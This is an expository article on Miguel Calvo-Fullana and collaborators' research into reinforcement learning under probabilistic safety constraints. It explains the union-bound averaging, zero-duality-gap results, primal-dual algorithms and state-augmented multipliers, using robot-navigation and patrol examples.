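# Miguel Calvo-Fullana's work on probabilistic safety constraints in reinforcement learning

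## What it means for a learning agent to be safe with high probability

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever collects more reward in total. Nothing in this procedure keeps the agent from doing damage while collecting reward. One remedy is to also require that, in nearly every run, the agent stay from start to finish within a set of states that the designer has marked as safe. Miguel Calvo-Fullana, an electrical engineer, helped to work out how an agent can learn under this requirement when nobody can write down the laws that govern its surroundings.

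Calvo-Fullana came to the problem from wireless communication. His doctorate, which he finished at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in 2017, dealt with networks of devices that harvest their own energy. That September he joined the University of Pennsylvania as a postdoctoral researcher, where he worked with Santiago Paternain, Luiz Chamon and Alejandro Ribeiro. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) set out the group's method in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. They revised the paper in 2022, and the online bibliography *Miguel Calvo-Fullana* dates its journal version to March 2023. The four also wrote two conference papers in 2019, one with an earlier version of the method and one on the mathematics of constrained learning in general.

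By 2021 Calvo-Fullana was in the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) showed that for some tasks with several requirements, no fixed weighting of rewards works. Calvo-Fullana now works at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, which lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in wireless communications under the Ramón y Cajal programme and as co-supervisor of three doctoral students with the computer scientist Anders Jonsson.

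Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) later derived the exact gradient of the probability that a whole run is safe, in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Weiqin Chen and Paternain were then at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Dharmashankar Subramanian was at IBM. Calvo-Fullana is not an author of this paper, and Paternain is the only person who worked on both it and the earlier one.

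### A robot crossing a room

Suppose a robot must cross a room full of obstacles to reach a charging point. Its *state* is its position on the floor, and its *action* is the movement it attempts next. Because its wheels can slip, the same action from the same position can lead to slightly different positions. The transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of reaching position $s_{t+1}$ after taking action $a_t$ at position $s_t$. If these probabilities depend only on the current position and action, and not on how the robot got there, then the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*. The robot is not given the probabilities, so it can only move and observe where it ends up.

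A *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weights of a neural network. A *run*, also called a trajectory or an episode, is one sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The same policy can produce different runs because both the policy and the wheels involve chance.

The reward describes the task. In their own navigation test Paternain and colleagues use minus the squared distance to the goal, so that every step spent far away costs something. The *value function* is the total reward that the policy earns on average over many runs of $T+1$ steps:

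$$V_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In a task without a natural end, the total reward could grow without limit, so researchers usually multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 12% of an immediate one. Paternain and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to adding up undiscounted rewards in a task that ends at a random time. If the robot continues after each step with probability γ, then $\gamma^t$ is the chance that it is still going at step $t$.

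A *policy gradient* method uses sampled runs to estimate how to change θ so that the value rises. After the robot completes a run, the algorithm computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for each action it took, which is the direction in θ that makes the action more likely, and multiplies it by the reward that followed. The sum of these terms is a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a small step along it makes the actions that preceded high reward more common.

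This calculation is usable because the unknown transition odds drop out of it. The probability of a run is a product, with one factor from the policy and one from the room for every step. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the room's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero. In its standard form, though, the method improves a total that builds up step by step. Staying safe for a whole run is not such a total, because a single unsafe step makes the run unsafe no matter how many other steps are safe.

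In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises one reward while meeting requirements on the others. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues require each of the other rewards to reach its own threshold. The robot might have to reach the charger quickly while keeping its average power use below a limit.

### The definition, and two weaker ones

Write $\mathcal{S}_0$ for the safe set, here all the floor outside the obstacles. Paternain and colleagues call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if

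$$P\left(\bigcap_{t \geq 0} \{s_t \in \mathcal{S}_0\} \;\middle|\; \pi_\theta\right) \geq 1 - \delta$$

The large ∩ stands for "and", so the robot must be in the safe set at step 0, at step 1, and at every later step. With δ = 0.001, at least 999 runs in a thousand must pass without contact. A run in which the robot grazes a table leg for one step counts as a failure, just as one in which it drives into the table and stays there does. The definition applies to a finished policy, so it doesn't limit how often the robot crashes while it learns.

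A designer can define several safe sets, each with its own δ, for instance one per obstacle. This allows a stricter limit on hitting a glass cabinet than on hitting a cushion, but the guarantee for the whole room is weaker than the guarantee for each obstacle. If the agent avoids each of five obstacles in 99.9% of runs, it is only guaranteed to avoid all five in at least 99.5% of runs, because in the worst case it hits each obstacle in different runs.

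Chen and colleagues use the same definition with a fixed last step $T$, which matters for long tasks. If the robot runs even a tiny risk at every step, and that risk doesn't shrink over time, its chance of staying safe forever is zero. A safety guarantee is therefore very hard to meet over an endless run, but may be reasonable over the first thousand steps.

Two weaker conditions resemble this one. In its 2019 conference paper, the group required only that $P(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_0) \geq 1 - \delta$ hold at each step separately. An even weaker condition applies only to the average of these probabilities over the run, which is the expected share of steps that the robot spends in the safe set. A policy that is safe for whole runs meets both, because a run cannot be safe throughout without being safe at each step. But a policy can meet both and still fall far short of safety over whole runs,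 as some arithmetic shows.

Suppose a run has 100 steps and the average safety is 0.95, so the robot spends an average of five steps per run in an obstacle. The number of safe runs then depends on how the unsafe steps are distributed across runs.

| How the unsafe steps fall | Safety at each step | Average safety | Runs safe from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last five steps of every run | 1 for 95 steps, then 0 | 0.95 | 0% |
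| Five steps of every run, at random moments | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0% |
| Every step of 5% of the runs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Each step fails independently with probability 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.6% |

The last figure is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. An average of 0.95 is therefore compatible with any share of safe runs from none to 95%. The condition on separate steps hardly helps, because a robot that hits something in every run can still satisfy it with δ = 0.05, as long as the timing varies enough that no step has more than a 5% chance of a collision.

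Real failures seldom match any row exactly. A robot that has driven into an obstacle tends to stay there for a few steps, so unsafe steps cluster and affect fewer runs than the same number of independent ones would. But the designer does not know in advance how much they will cluster. The chance of a safe run also depends on its length. If failures are independent, each step must be safe with probability of about 0.9995 for 95% of 100-step runs to be safe, and the same robot would complete only about 60% of 1,000-step runs safely.

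Whether an average is good enough depends on the harm. For battery use or time spent patrolling a corridor, the total over the run is what anyone cares about, and an average constraint describes the requirement exactly. Chen and colleagues give autonomous driving as the opposite case, where "even one collision is unacceptable" and a low rate of violations is no comfort. (A sufficiently strict average does imply safety for whole runs, and the Pennsylvania group built its method on that fact.)

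### Why not simply penalise collisions?

The obvious alternative is to leave the learning method alone and change the reward. Each step in the safe set earns a bonus $w$, which comes to the same thing as a fine for each step outside it:

$$r_w(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + w\,\mathbb{1}(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_0)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Any standard algorithm can maximise this sum, and many practitioners do. Paternain and colleagues object that nobody knows what $w$ should be. The designer wants a probability, say 99% of runs without a collision, and no simple formula converts that probability into a weight.

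Suppose the robot can choose between a short route, on which 5% of runs spend ten steps inside an obstacle, and a detour that is always safe but earns 10 fewer units of reward. The short route averages 0.5 unsafe steps per run, so the robot takes the detour only if $0.5w$ exceeds 10, or $w$ exceeds 20. If someone moves a cupboard and the detour now earns 30 fewer units, the weight must exceed 60, and a robot trained with $w = 25$ goes back to the dangerous route. The requirement that 99% of runs be safe has not changed. To set the weight correctly, the designer would have needed to know the collision rates and rewards of both routes, which the robot is supposed to find out.

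If every route to the charger carries some risk, setting the penalty weight very high can make it best for the robot to stay put, which keeps it safe but means it never reaches the charger. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025), which Calvo-Fullana co-authored, describes the same dilemma, in which heavy penalties make agents overcautious and light ones risk violations. Both problems appear in the comparison with fixed weights in the Pennsylvania group's own navigation test.

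Paternain and colleagues add a more philosophical reason, taken from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which is that a reward should specify what the robot should achieve and leave open how. This is less persuasive than the practical complaint about tuning. Staying off the furniture is arguably part of what the designer wants, so one could put it in the reward without breaking Sutton and Barto's rule.

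Calvo-Fullana and his colleagues also consider two other remedies. Optimising for the worst possible outcome gives policies that are too conservative in ordinary conditions. Correcting each action just before the robot carries it out, using data about the room from earlier runs, is reliable only near places the robot has already seen. With explicit constraints, the designer states the tolerated risk directly and the algorithm finds the weights.

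For a problem like the robot's, suitable weights exist in principle. Paternain and colleagues prove that, if averages replace the probabilities and any policy is allowed, weights and constraints describe the same set of best trade-offs between reward and safety. Their objection to hand-set weights is therefore that they are laborious to find. In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues went further and presented a task for which no fixed weights are good enough.

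In that task, an agent moves between a hub and two rooms. It must enter one of the rooms when it is in the hub, and it can stay or return to the hub when it is in a room. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each room and as much of the remaining time as possible in the hub. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

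If weights replace the two requirements, a step in the hub earns 1 and a step in either room earns that room's weight. If a weight is above 1, the agent does best to stay in the room with the higher weight. If both are below 1, it does best to shuttle between the hub and a room, which puts it in the hub half the time and leaves too little time for the rooms. If one weight is exactly 1 and the other is lower, it has no reason to visit the room with the lower weight. The coin-tossing policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, but then every policy earns the same, so the reward can't distinguish it from a policy that never enters the second room.

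With constraints, the designer doesn't have to search for weights, but the learning algorithm still has to satisfy the constraints. A robot can easily estimate its probability of a safe run by driving many times and counting the safe runs. It also needs to know how to change θ to raise that probability, and Paternain and colleagues saw "no straightforward way" to work that out when they wrote the paper.

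## Replacing the probability with an average

The chance that the robot is safe at one particular step is much easier to work with than the chance that it is safe at all of them. Averaged over many runs, the safety indicator $\mathbb{1}(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_0)$ from the penalised reward is exactly the probability of being safe at step $t$. Paternain and colleagues average these probabilities over the $T+1$ steps of a run:

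$$U_T(\theta) = \frac{P(s_0 \in \mathcal{S}_0) + P(s_1 \in \mathcal{S}_0) + \cdots + P(s_T \in \mathcal{S}_0)}{T+1} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safe steps}]}{T+1}$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the value function, with a reward of $1/(T+1)$ for every step the robot spends in the safe set. A policy gradient method can therefore estimate how $U_T$ changes with θ the same way it does for the original reward, and the unknown transition probabilities again drop out.

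### Counting unsafe steps

Requiring $U_T \geq 1 - \delta$ is not enough. Every (1 − δ)-safe policy meets this condition, but so can a robot that hits something in every run, as the arithmetic for 100-step runs showed. Paternain and colleagues therefore tighten the constraint by a slack ε, so that it reads $U_T \geq 1 - \delta + \varepsilon$, and they choose $\varepsilon = \delta T/(T+1)$. The two δ terms nearly cancel:

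$$U_T(\theta) \geq 1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$$

With 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the average safety must reach 0.9995. If $N$ is the number of unsafe steps in a run, the expected share of unsafe steps is $\mathbb{E}[N]/(T+1)$, so the constraint is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}[N] \leq \delta$. In this example, the robot may average at most one step outside the safe set per twenty runs.

The proof that this is strict enough takes one line. A run fails if $N$ is at least 1, and the average of a count is at least the probability that the count isn't zero:

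$$P(\text{the run leaves } \mathcal{S}_0) = P(N \geq 1) \leq \mathbb{E}[N] = \sum_{t=0}^{T} P(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_0) \leq \delta$$

This is the *union bound* (Boole's inequality). The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The bound holds whether or not unsafe steps cluster, so the designer no longer needs to know how those steps are distributed across runs.

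Control engineers had already used the inequality for this purpose. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit a 2015 paper by Ono and others with replacing a probability with an expected count in the same way. Paternain and colleagues applied this method to an agent that doesn't know its transition probabilities, and combined it with a result about multipliers that makes the averaged problem solvable.

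A tighter constraint may leave no policy that satisfies it. Paternain and colleagues prove that some policy does satisfy it if a (1 − δ/(T+1))-safe policy exists, which in the example means one that is safe in 99.95% of runs. Even if the robot spends all 100 steps inside an obstacle in the other 0.05% of runs, the expected count is 0.05, which is within the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a policy that fails for a single step in 5% of runs also meets the constraint. But suppose the floor is so slippery that even the most careful policy fails in 1% of runs and then stays in the obstacle for ten steps. The expected count is then 0.1, twice the limit, so the averaged problem has no solution, although the robot is far safer than the designer asked.

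### How much stricter the average is

If a failed run contains $m$ unsafe steps on average, the constraint limits the share of failed runs to $\delta/m$. This limit equals the $\delta$ the designer requested only when every failed run contains exactly one unsafe step. If a robot that has driven under a table needs 20 steps to get out, then at $\delta = 0.05$ it may fail in only 0.25% of runs, a limit 20 times stricter than the 5% requested.

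The choice of routes from the discussion of penalties shows what this does to behaviour. With δ = 0.05 the short route, on which 5% of runs spend ten steps in an obstacle, is acceptable as it stands. Its expected count, though, is 0.5, ten times the limit. The best policy under the average constraint takes the short route in only 10% of runs and the safe detour in the rest, which costs it 9 of the 10 units of reward at stake. (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, later put a general bound on this loss.)

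The excess strictness comes from counting the same failure many times. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, remove it by counting only the first unsafe step. They add a memory bit to the state, which stays at 1 while the run is safe and drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. The number of drops is still a sum over steps, but it is always 0 or 1 in any run, so its expectation equals the probability of failure. Their method plans with a known model of the system, which the robot in the room does not have.

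The exact count also has a drawback, because unsafe steps carry no penalty after the bit has dropped. From then on, only the reward can favor leaving the obstacle. The definition of a (1 − δ)-safe policy also ignores unsafe steps after the first, while the stricter average constraint counts them. Where time spent in danger adds to the damage, the designer may want some of that extra strictness.

Training can also be easier with the average. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, using an algorithm that can handle either form of constraint. Constraining the exact probability tended to stall learning, possibly because the only safety feedback from each run was whether the whole run was safe. They switched to a smoothed version of the average constraint, in which the cost keeps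 falling as the robot moves further inside the safe set. The smoothed cost is never lower than the original, so the union bound still applies.

### Tasks without a fixed end

For endless tasks Paternain and colleagues discount the safety count with the same factor γ as the reward. The designer picks a time $T_0$ up to which the robot must be safe, and the constraint becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t \notin \mathcal{S}_0) \leq \gamma^{T_0}\delta$$

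Every step up to $T_0$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^{T_0}$. Leaving out the later steps and dividing by this weight shows that the expected number of unsafe steps up to $T_0$ is at most δ. By the union bound, the probability of any unsafe step up to $T_0$ is also at most δ, so the policy is (1 − δ)-safe up to $T_0$, with no guarantee afterwards.

The allowance shrinks quickly as the protected period grows. With the settings from the group's navigation test, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.001, protecting 100 steps requires keeping the discounted expected number of unsafe steps below about 0.000006. The weights also make the constraint much stricter on early failures than on late ones. If a failure lasts one step and always happens at the start, the robot may fail in six runs per million, but if it always happens at the hundredth step, the limit is one run in a thousand. The constraint also allows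 a robot to stay safe for 300 steps, then drive into an obstacle in every run and stay there forever.

Paternain and colleagues can guarantee a feasible policy only under a correspondingly strict condition. Some policy must be $(1 - \gamma^{T_0}(1-\gamma)\delta)$-safe over the endless run, which here allows about three failures in ten million runs. For a task that stops after 100 steps, the equivalent condition allows one failure in 100,000 runs.

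Many practitioners discount even when runs have a fixed length, and Mestres and colleagues got better results in their experiments by doing so. They also worked out how discounting weakens the guarantee if the designer keeps the original allowance of δ/(T+1) per step. Their humanoid makes 500 decisions in a ten-second run. By their formula, γ = 0.999 would let the failure rate rise to at most 1.3δ, but γ = 0.99 would let it rise to about 30δ, which guarantees nothing when δ is above about 1/30. A designer who wants the full guarantee can compensate by making the already strict constraint stricter.

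### Why multipliers can solve the averaged problem

The average form also helps with finding the best trade-off between reward and safety. Suppose the designer adds the constraint $U(\pi) \geq c$ to the reward with a multiplier λ of zero or more, and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) + \lambda\,(U(\pi) - c)$$

This expression is the *Lagrangian*. For a fixed λ, maximising it is an ordinary learning problem with a bonus for safe steps. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest Lagrangian that any policy reaches, and $P^\star$ the best reward under the constraint. The best constrained policy has $U \geq c$, so its Lagrangian is at least $P^\star$. Each multiplier λ therefore gives an upper limit $d(\lambda)$ on $P^\star$. The lowest of these limits is $D^\star$, and the difference $D^\star - P^\star$ is the *duality gap*.

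Finding the lowest limit is a much smaller problem than searching through policies directly. The function $d$ is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and it has only one variable per constraint. A room with five obstacles needs five multipliers, regardless of the size of the neural network. But the search gives the right answer only if the gap is zero, and there was reason to doubt that because the learning problem isn't convex. For example, if one policy passes a table on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their action probabilities at each position can send the robot into the table.

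*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is nevertheless zero. The proof requires that the rewards are bounded, that the designer allows any policy at all, and that *Slater's condition* holds, meaning that at least one policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. In the safety problem, Slater's condition holds if some policy is slightly safer than the (1 − δ/(T+1))-safe one.

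The proof represents each policy by its *occupation measure* $\rho(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that the robot spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Reward and safety are both weighted sums of these shares, so both are linear in $\rho$. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupation measure is a mixture of theirs. In the table example, a robot following this third policy picks a side at the start of each run and keeps to it, passing left in some runs and right in others.

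The *perturbation function* $P(\xi)$ is the best reward achievable when the safety threshold rises from $c$ to $c + \xi$. An equal mixture of the best policies for two thresholds meets the threshold midway between them and earns the average of their rewards. The best policy for that midway threshold earns at least as much. The graph of $P(\xi)$ therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, so the function is concave. By a standard theorem, concavity and Slater's condition together rule out a duality gap.

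In the two-route example, the graph is a straight line. Reducing the allowed number of unsafe steps by 0.1 lowers the reward by 2 units, because the robot has to take the detour more often. The slope is therefore 20 units of reward per unsafe step, which is both the best multiplier and the penalty weight at which the two routes scored equally.

Maximising the Lagrangian with the best multiplier gives the optimal value of the constrained problem but may not give a policy that solves it, although Paternain and colleagues describe the two problems as equivalent. At λ = 20 the short route, the detour and every mixture of them score the same, so maximising the Lagrangian does not identify the mixture that the constraint requires. The same problem occurs in the task with a hub and two rooms.

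### Neural networks and uncertain models

The theorem allows any policy, but a real robot can only use those that its network can represent. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number κ (their own symbol is ϵ). For every conceivable policy, some θ must reproduce its action probabilities to within a total difference of κ in each state. The best value that multipliers reach with the network, $D^\star_\theta$, then satisfies

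$$P^\star \geq D^\star_\theta \geq P^\star - \left(B_r + \lVert\lambda^\star_\kappa\rVert_1\right)\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $B_r$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $\lVert\lambda^\star_\kappa\rVert_1$ is the sum of the best multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The error shrinks in proportion to κ, so the group writes that there is "(almost) no price to pay" for using a network.

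The possible loss looks less negligible in numbers. In the navigation test, $B_r$ is 144.5, the largest possible squared distance to the goal, and with γ = 0.95 the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20. Even without the multipliers, the possible error is 2,890 times κ. A network that matches every policy to within 0.01 could lose about 29 units of reward, as much as a robot that stops 1.2 units short of the goal and stays there forever. This is a worst-case figure, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

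It is also doubtful whether κ is small in practice. The 2019 paper notes that commonly used networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't approximate every policy. For example, a bell curve over directions cannot represent "left or right, but not straight on". The policy in the group's navigation test is a bell curve with a learned mean and a fixed spread, so the theorem offers little assurance about it. The paper also notes that computing $d(\lambda)$ may be intractable, because it requires finding the best policy for given multipliers.

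A small experiment in the 2019 paper shows both effects. An agent has to cross a grid over one of two bridges, and must avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When a single policy gradient step replaced that algorithm, the gap shrank more slowly. The group then merged neighbouring cells into blocks, and the agent had to act the same way throughout each block. This widened the gap, and with the coarsest grid the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

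The zero duality gap in ordinary constrained problems was partly known before 2019. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. They prove that the gap can be positive when the transition probabilities may lie anywhere within a given range and a policy is judged by its worst-case reward and worst-case constraint value over that range.

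Ma and colleagues' counterexample has two states. The agent earns reward in the first but must also spend some time in the second, and its attempts to move there succeed with an unknown probability. The worst case for the reward is that attempts often succeed, because the agent then leaves the first state, while the worst case for the constraint is that they seldom succeed. No single occupation measure describes both cases, so the mixing argument fails and the graph of the best reward is not concave. With a discount factor of 0.5, a success probability anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and a threshold halfway to the highest achievable one, the best constrained value is 1.70, while the best multiplier gives 1.73. This gap is small, and Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual algorithm might still converge to the best policy. But anyone who trains a robot in simulation and wants a margin for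 differences between the simulation and the real room can no longer rely on the 2019 theorem.

The result also depends on the constraint being an average. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show that a gap can appear even under Slater's condition when the constraint limits the highest cost along a run, because such a constraint isn't linear in the occupation measure. The probability of a safe run isn't linear in it either. For the original probabilistic constraint, Chen and colleagues show only that the gap is at most $\lambda\delta T/(T+1)$, where λ is the best multiplier of the tightened average problem. Cordiano and colleagues prove a zero gap for that constraint, but their policy needs the extra memory bit that records whether the run has already failed.

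## The primal-dual algorithm and its tests

Solving the averaged problem requires finding the policy parameters θ and one multiplier for each safe set. Paternain and colleagues search for both together. Their algorithm improves the policy slightly for the current multipliers, adjusts the multipliers according to how safe the robot was, and repeats both steps thousands of times.

### One iteration

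Each iteration starts with one run under the current policy. For every step of the run, the algorithm computes a combined reward:

$$r_\lambda(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \sum_i \lambda_i\left(\mathbb{1}(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_i) - c_i\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is the share of steps that the robot must spend in safe set $i$. Subtracting it lowers the score of every policy by the same amount, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The algorithm takes one ordinary policy gradient step on this reward and then updates each multiplier:

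$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \left[\lambda_i - \eta_\lambda\left(\hat{U}_i - c_i\right)\right]_+$$

$\hat{U}_i$ is the share of steps in the run that were safe, $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size, and the brackets with the plus sign turn a negative result into zero. After a run that was less safe than required, the multiplier rises and unsafe steps cost more in the next iteration. (The algorithm listing in the paper has a plus in place of the minus, which would make safety less important after every unsafe run. The group's own derivation has the minus.)

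In an example with one obstacle, runs of 100 steps and δ = 0.05, the tightened threshold $c$ is 0.9995. If $\eta_\lambda$ = 0.05, a run with one unsafe step raises the multiplier by 0.000475 and a safe run lowers it by 0.000025, so nineteen safe runs cancel one unsafe run. The multiplier holds steady only when the robot averages one unsafe step per twenty runs, which is the most the constraint allows.

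For tasks with no fixed end, the algorithm ends each run at a random time that depends on γ. The multipliers should change much more slowly than the policy, so that the reward stays almost constant while the policy is updated.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

The group's convergence theorem covers a slower version of the algorithm, which trains the policy to completion before each multiplier update. It requires Slater's condition and a network that can approximate any policy. Above all, it requires a reinforcement learning solver that gets within some β of the highest possible combined reward, whatever the multipliers are.

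Under these assumptions, the upper limit $d(\lambda)$ comes within β + ε of the best constrained reward, apart from a term proportional to the step size, after at most

$$K \leq \frac{\lVert\lambda^0 - \lambda^\star\rVert^2}{2\eta_\lambda\varepsilon}$$

updates. (This ε is the accuracy of the search and has nothing to do with the slack.) With five multipliers that start at zero and end no higher than 2.835, the largest value in the group's test, an accuracy of one unit of reward takes at most about 400 updates. But each of them involves a complete training run.

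The assumption about the solver is strong. A robot that has learned to pass a table on the left may never discover a much better route on the right, because every small change to its policy makes it perform worse. Paternain and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because such algorithms perform well in practice. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) object that solving the full learning problem at every iteration is computationally intractable. For the faster version, which takes one gradient step per iteration, the Pennsylvania group relies on earlier proofs for methods whose policy changes much faster than their multipliers.

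Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem is about the value $d(\lambda)$ and doesn't establish that the robot's final policy meets the constraints.

### The navigation test

The group tested the faster version on a simulated 10-by-10-unit map with five obstacles. They required a safety level of 0.999 for each obstacle, set γ to 0.95 and trained for 40,000 iterations. Every 4,000 iterations, they evaluated the policy 500 times.

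Mean safety reached the target for all five obstacles after about 10,000 iterations, and the spread between evaluations then narrowed. Reward levelled off at around 25,000 iterations. The final policy was safer than required, which Paternain and colleagues attribute to the one-step algorithm being approximate.

The multipliers also indicated how much avoiding each obstacle reduced the reward. A round obstacle in the middle of the map had the lowest multiplier, 1.128, because the robot could easily go around it. A rectangular one near the goal forced a long detour and had the highest, 2.835. The group then removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the robot. Reward improved most without the rectangle and least without the round obstacle, as expected if a multiplier measures how much a constraint reduces reward.

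With all five weights fixed at 1.128, the robot never reached the required safety. With all five at 2.835, it was safe but earned less reward than under the adaptive method. These results are good evidence against using the same weight for all five, but weaker evidence against penalties in general, because a patient designer could tune each weight separately. The group didn't compare its method with separately tuned weights or with any other constrained algorithm.

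Five hundred evaluations are also few for such a high target. If each evaluation is one run, a policy that hits an obstacle in one run in 200, five times the permitted rate, has an 8% chance of completing all 500 without a collision. It takes about 3,000 runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. The group doesn't specify whether an evaluation scores a whole run as safe or unsafe, or measures its share of safe steps.

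A bigger problem is that the test doesn't seem to have used the slack on which the safety theorem depends. The description gives a required level of 0.999, but no slack or period over which the robot must stay safe. To guarantee that 99.9% of runs avoid an obstacle for 100 steps, the threshold on the discounted share of safe steps would have to be about 0.9999997. A threshold of 0.999 would allow the robot to hit a given obstacle within 50 steps in 26% of runs, and it guarantees nothing beyond about 76 steps. The theorem doesn't explain why the robot's measured safety was much better than this.

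### When the multipliers cannot single out a policy

In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues presented a task with a hub and two rooms that shows a more basic difficulty, one that longer training does not fix. The best value for both multipliers is 1, and at that value every policy scores the same as the coin toss that solves the task.

Such ties are probably common. With fixed multipliers, the agent faces an ordinary learning problem, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Constrained problems, however, often have only random solutions, like the coin toss. The best constrained policy always maximises the combined reward at the best multipliers, so if it has to be random, it ties with at least one deterministic policy. A learning algorithm that maximises the combined reward does not favour the random one.

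The group ran a primal-dual algorithm on this task for 400,000 runs of ten steps, and it never settled. While the first room's multiplier was below 1, the agent left that room immediately. Its time there fell short of the requirement, so the multiplier rose. Once the multiplier was above 1 and higher than the other room's, the agent learned to stay there permanently, and the multiplier fell again. The policy lagged behind the multiplier because the agent had to relearn its behaviour each time. In one cycle the multiplier passed 1 at about run 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about run 390,000.

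The agent spent the right amount of time in each room on average over many runs, but no single policy did so. A designer who stops training and installs the latest policy gets an agent that neglects at least one room. Averaging all the policies would work in theory, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical, and averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour.

### Making the multipliers part of the state

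To address this, the group keeps updating the multipliers after training ends. During training, the policy receives the multipliers as input along with the agent's position. The algorithm draws the multipliers' values at random, and the agent learns the best behaviour for each combination. In operation, the multipliers start at zero, and the agent updates them at regular intervals with the same rule as before.

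As long as a multiplier stays above zero, it is then proportional to the agent's accumulated shortfall in the time it must spend in a room. In the hub task, the agent changed its behaviour as soon as a multiplier crossed 1, because it had already learned what to do for values below and above 1.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the agent's long-run averages satisfy every constraint and its average reward comes within $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest amount by which a one-step reward can differ from its threshold. They assume that some policy satisfies all the constraints with a margin, and that the agent's record between two updates is an unbiased sample of its long-run behaviour. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four constraints in each of 100 trials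 of 200,000 steps.

This guarantee suits a patrol, where a robot can make up for a missed visit later, but it is much less suitable for avoiding collisions. Suppose a robot repeats the same 100-step job indefinitely, with the tightened threshold from the union bound. The long-run share of failed runs is at most δ, but some runs are riskier than others. With the two routes from the earlier example, the robot takes the short one whenever its multiplier is below 20. Each of those runs has a 5% chance of failure, even if the designer asked for 1%. Collisions then push the multiplier up, and the robot takes the detour for a while.

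Calvo-Fullana's later work with the method has been on robot patrols. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, uses the multipliers to coordinate several robots that cannot see each other's positions. The robots relay one-bit messages about which regions are occupied, and each keeps its own copy of the multipliers. When a region goes unvisited, its multiplier rises until a robot heads there.

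In simulations from a 2025 paper by Agorio and colleagues, five robots successfully patrolled six regions while the radio links between them failed at random. To keep errors from lost messages from accumulating, each robot scales its old multipliers by 1 − α at every update. With this scaling, the time spent in a region may fall short of the requirement by up to $\sqrt{\alpha M}$, where $M$ is the number of regions. With six regions and α = 0.001, a region that needs attention 30% of the time is guaranteed only about 22%, unless the designer raises the thresholds to compensate.

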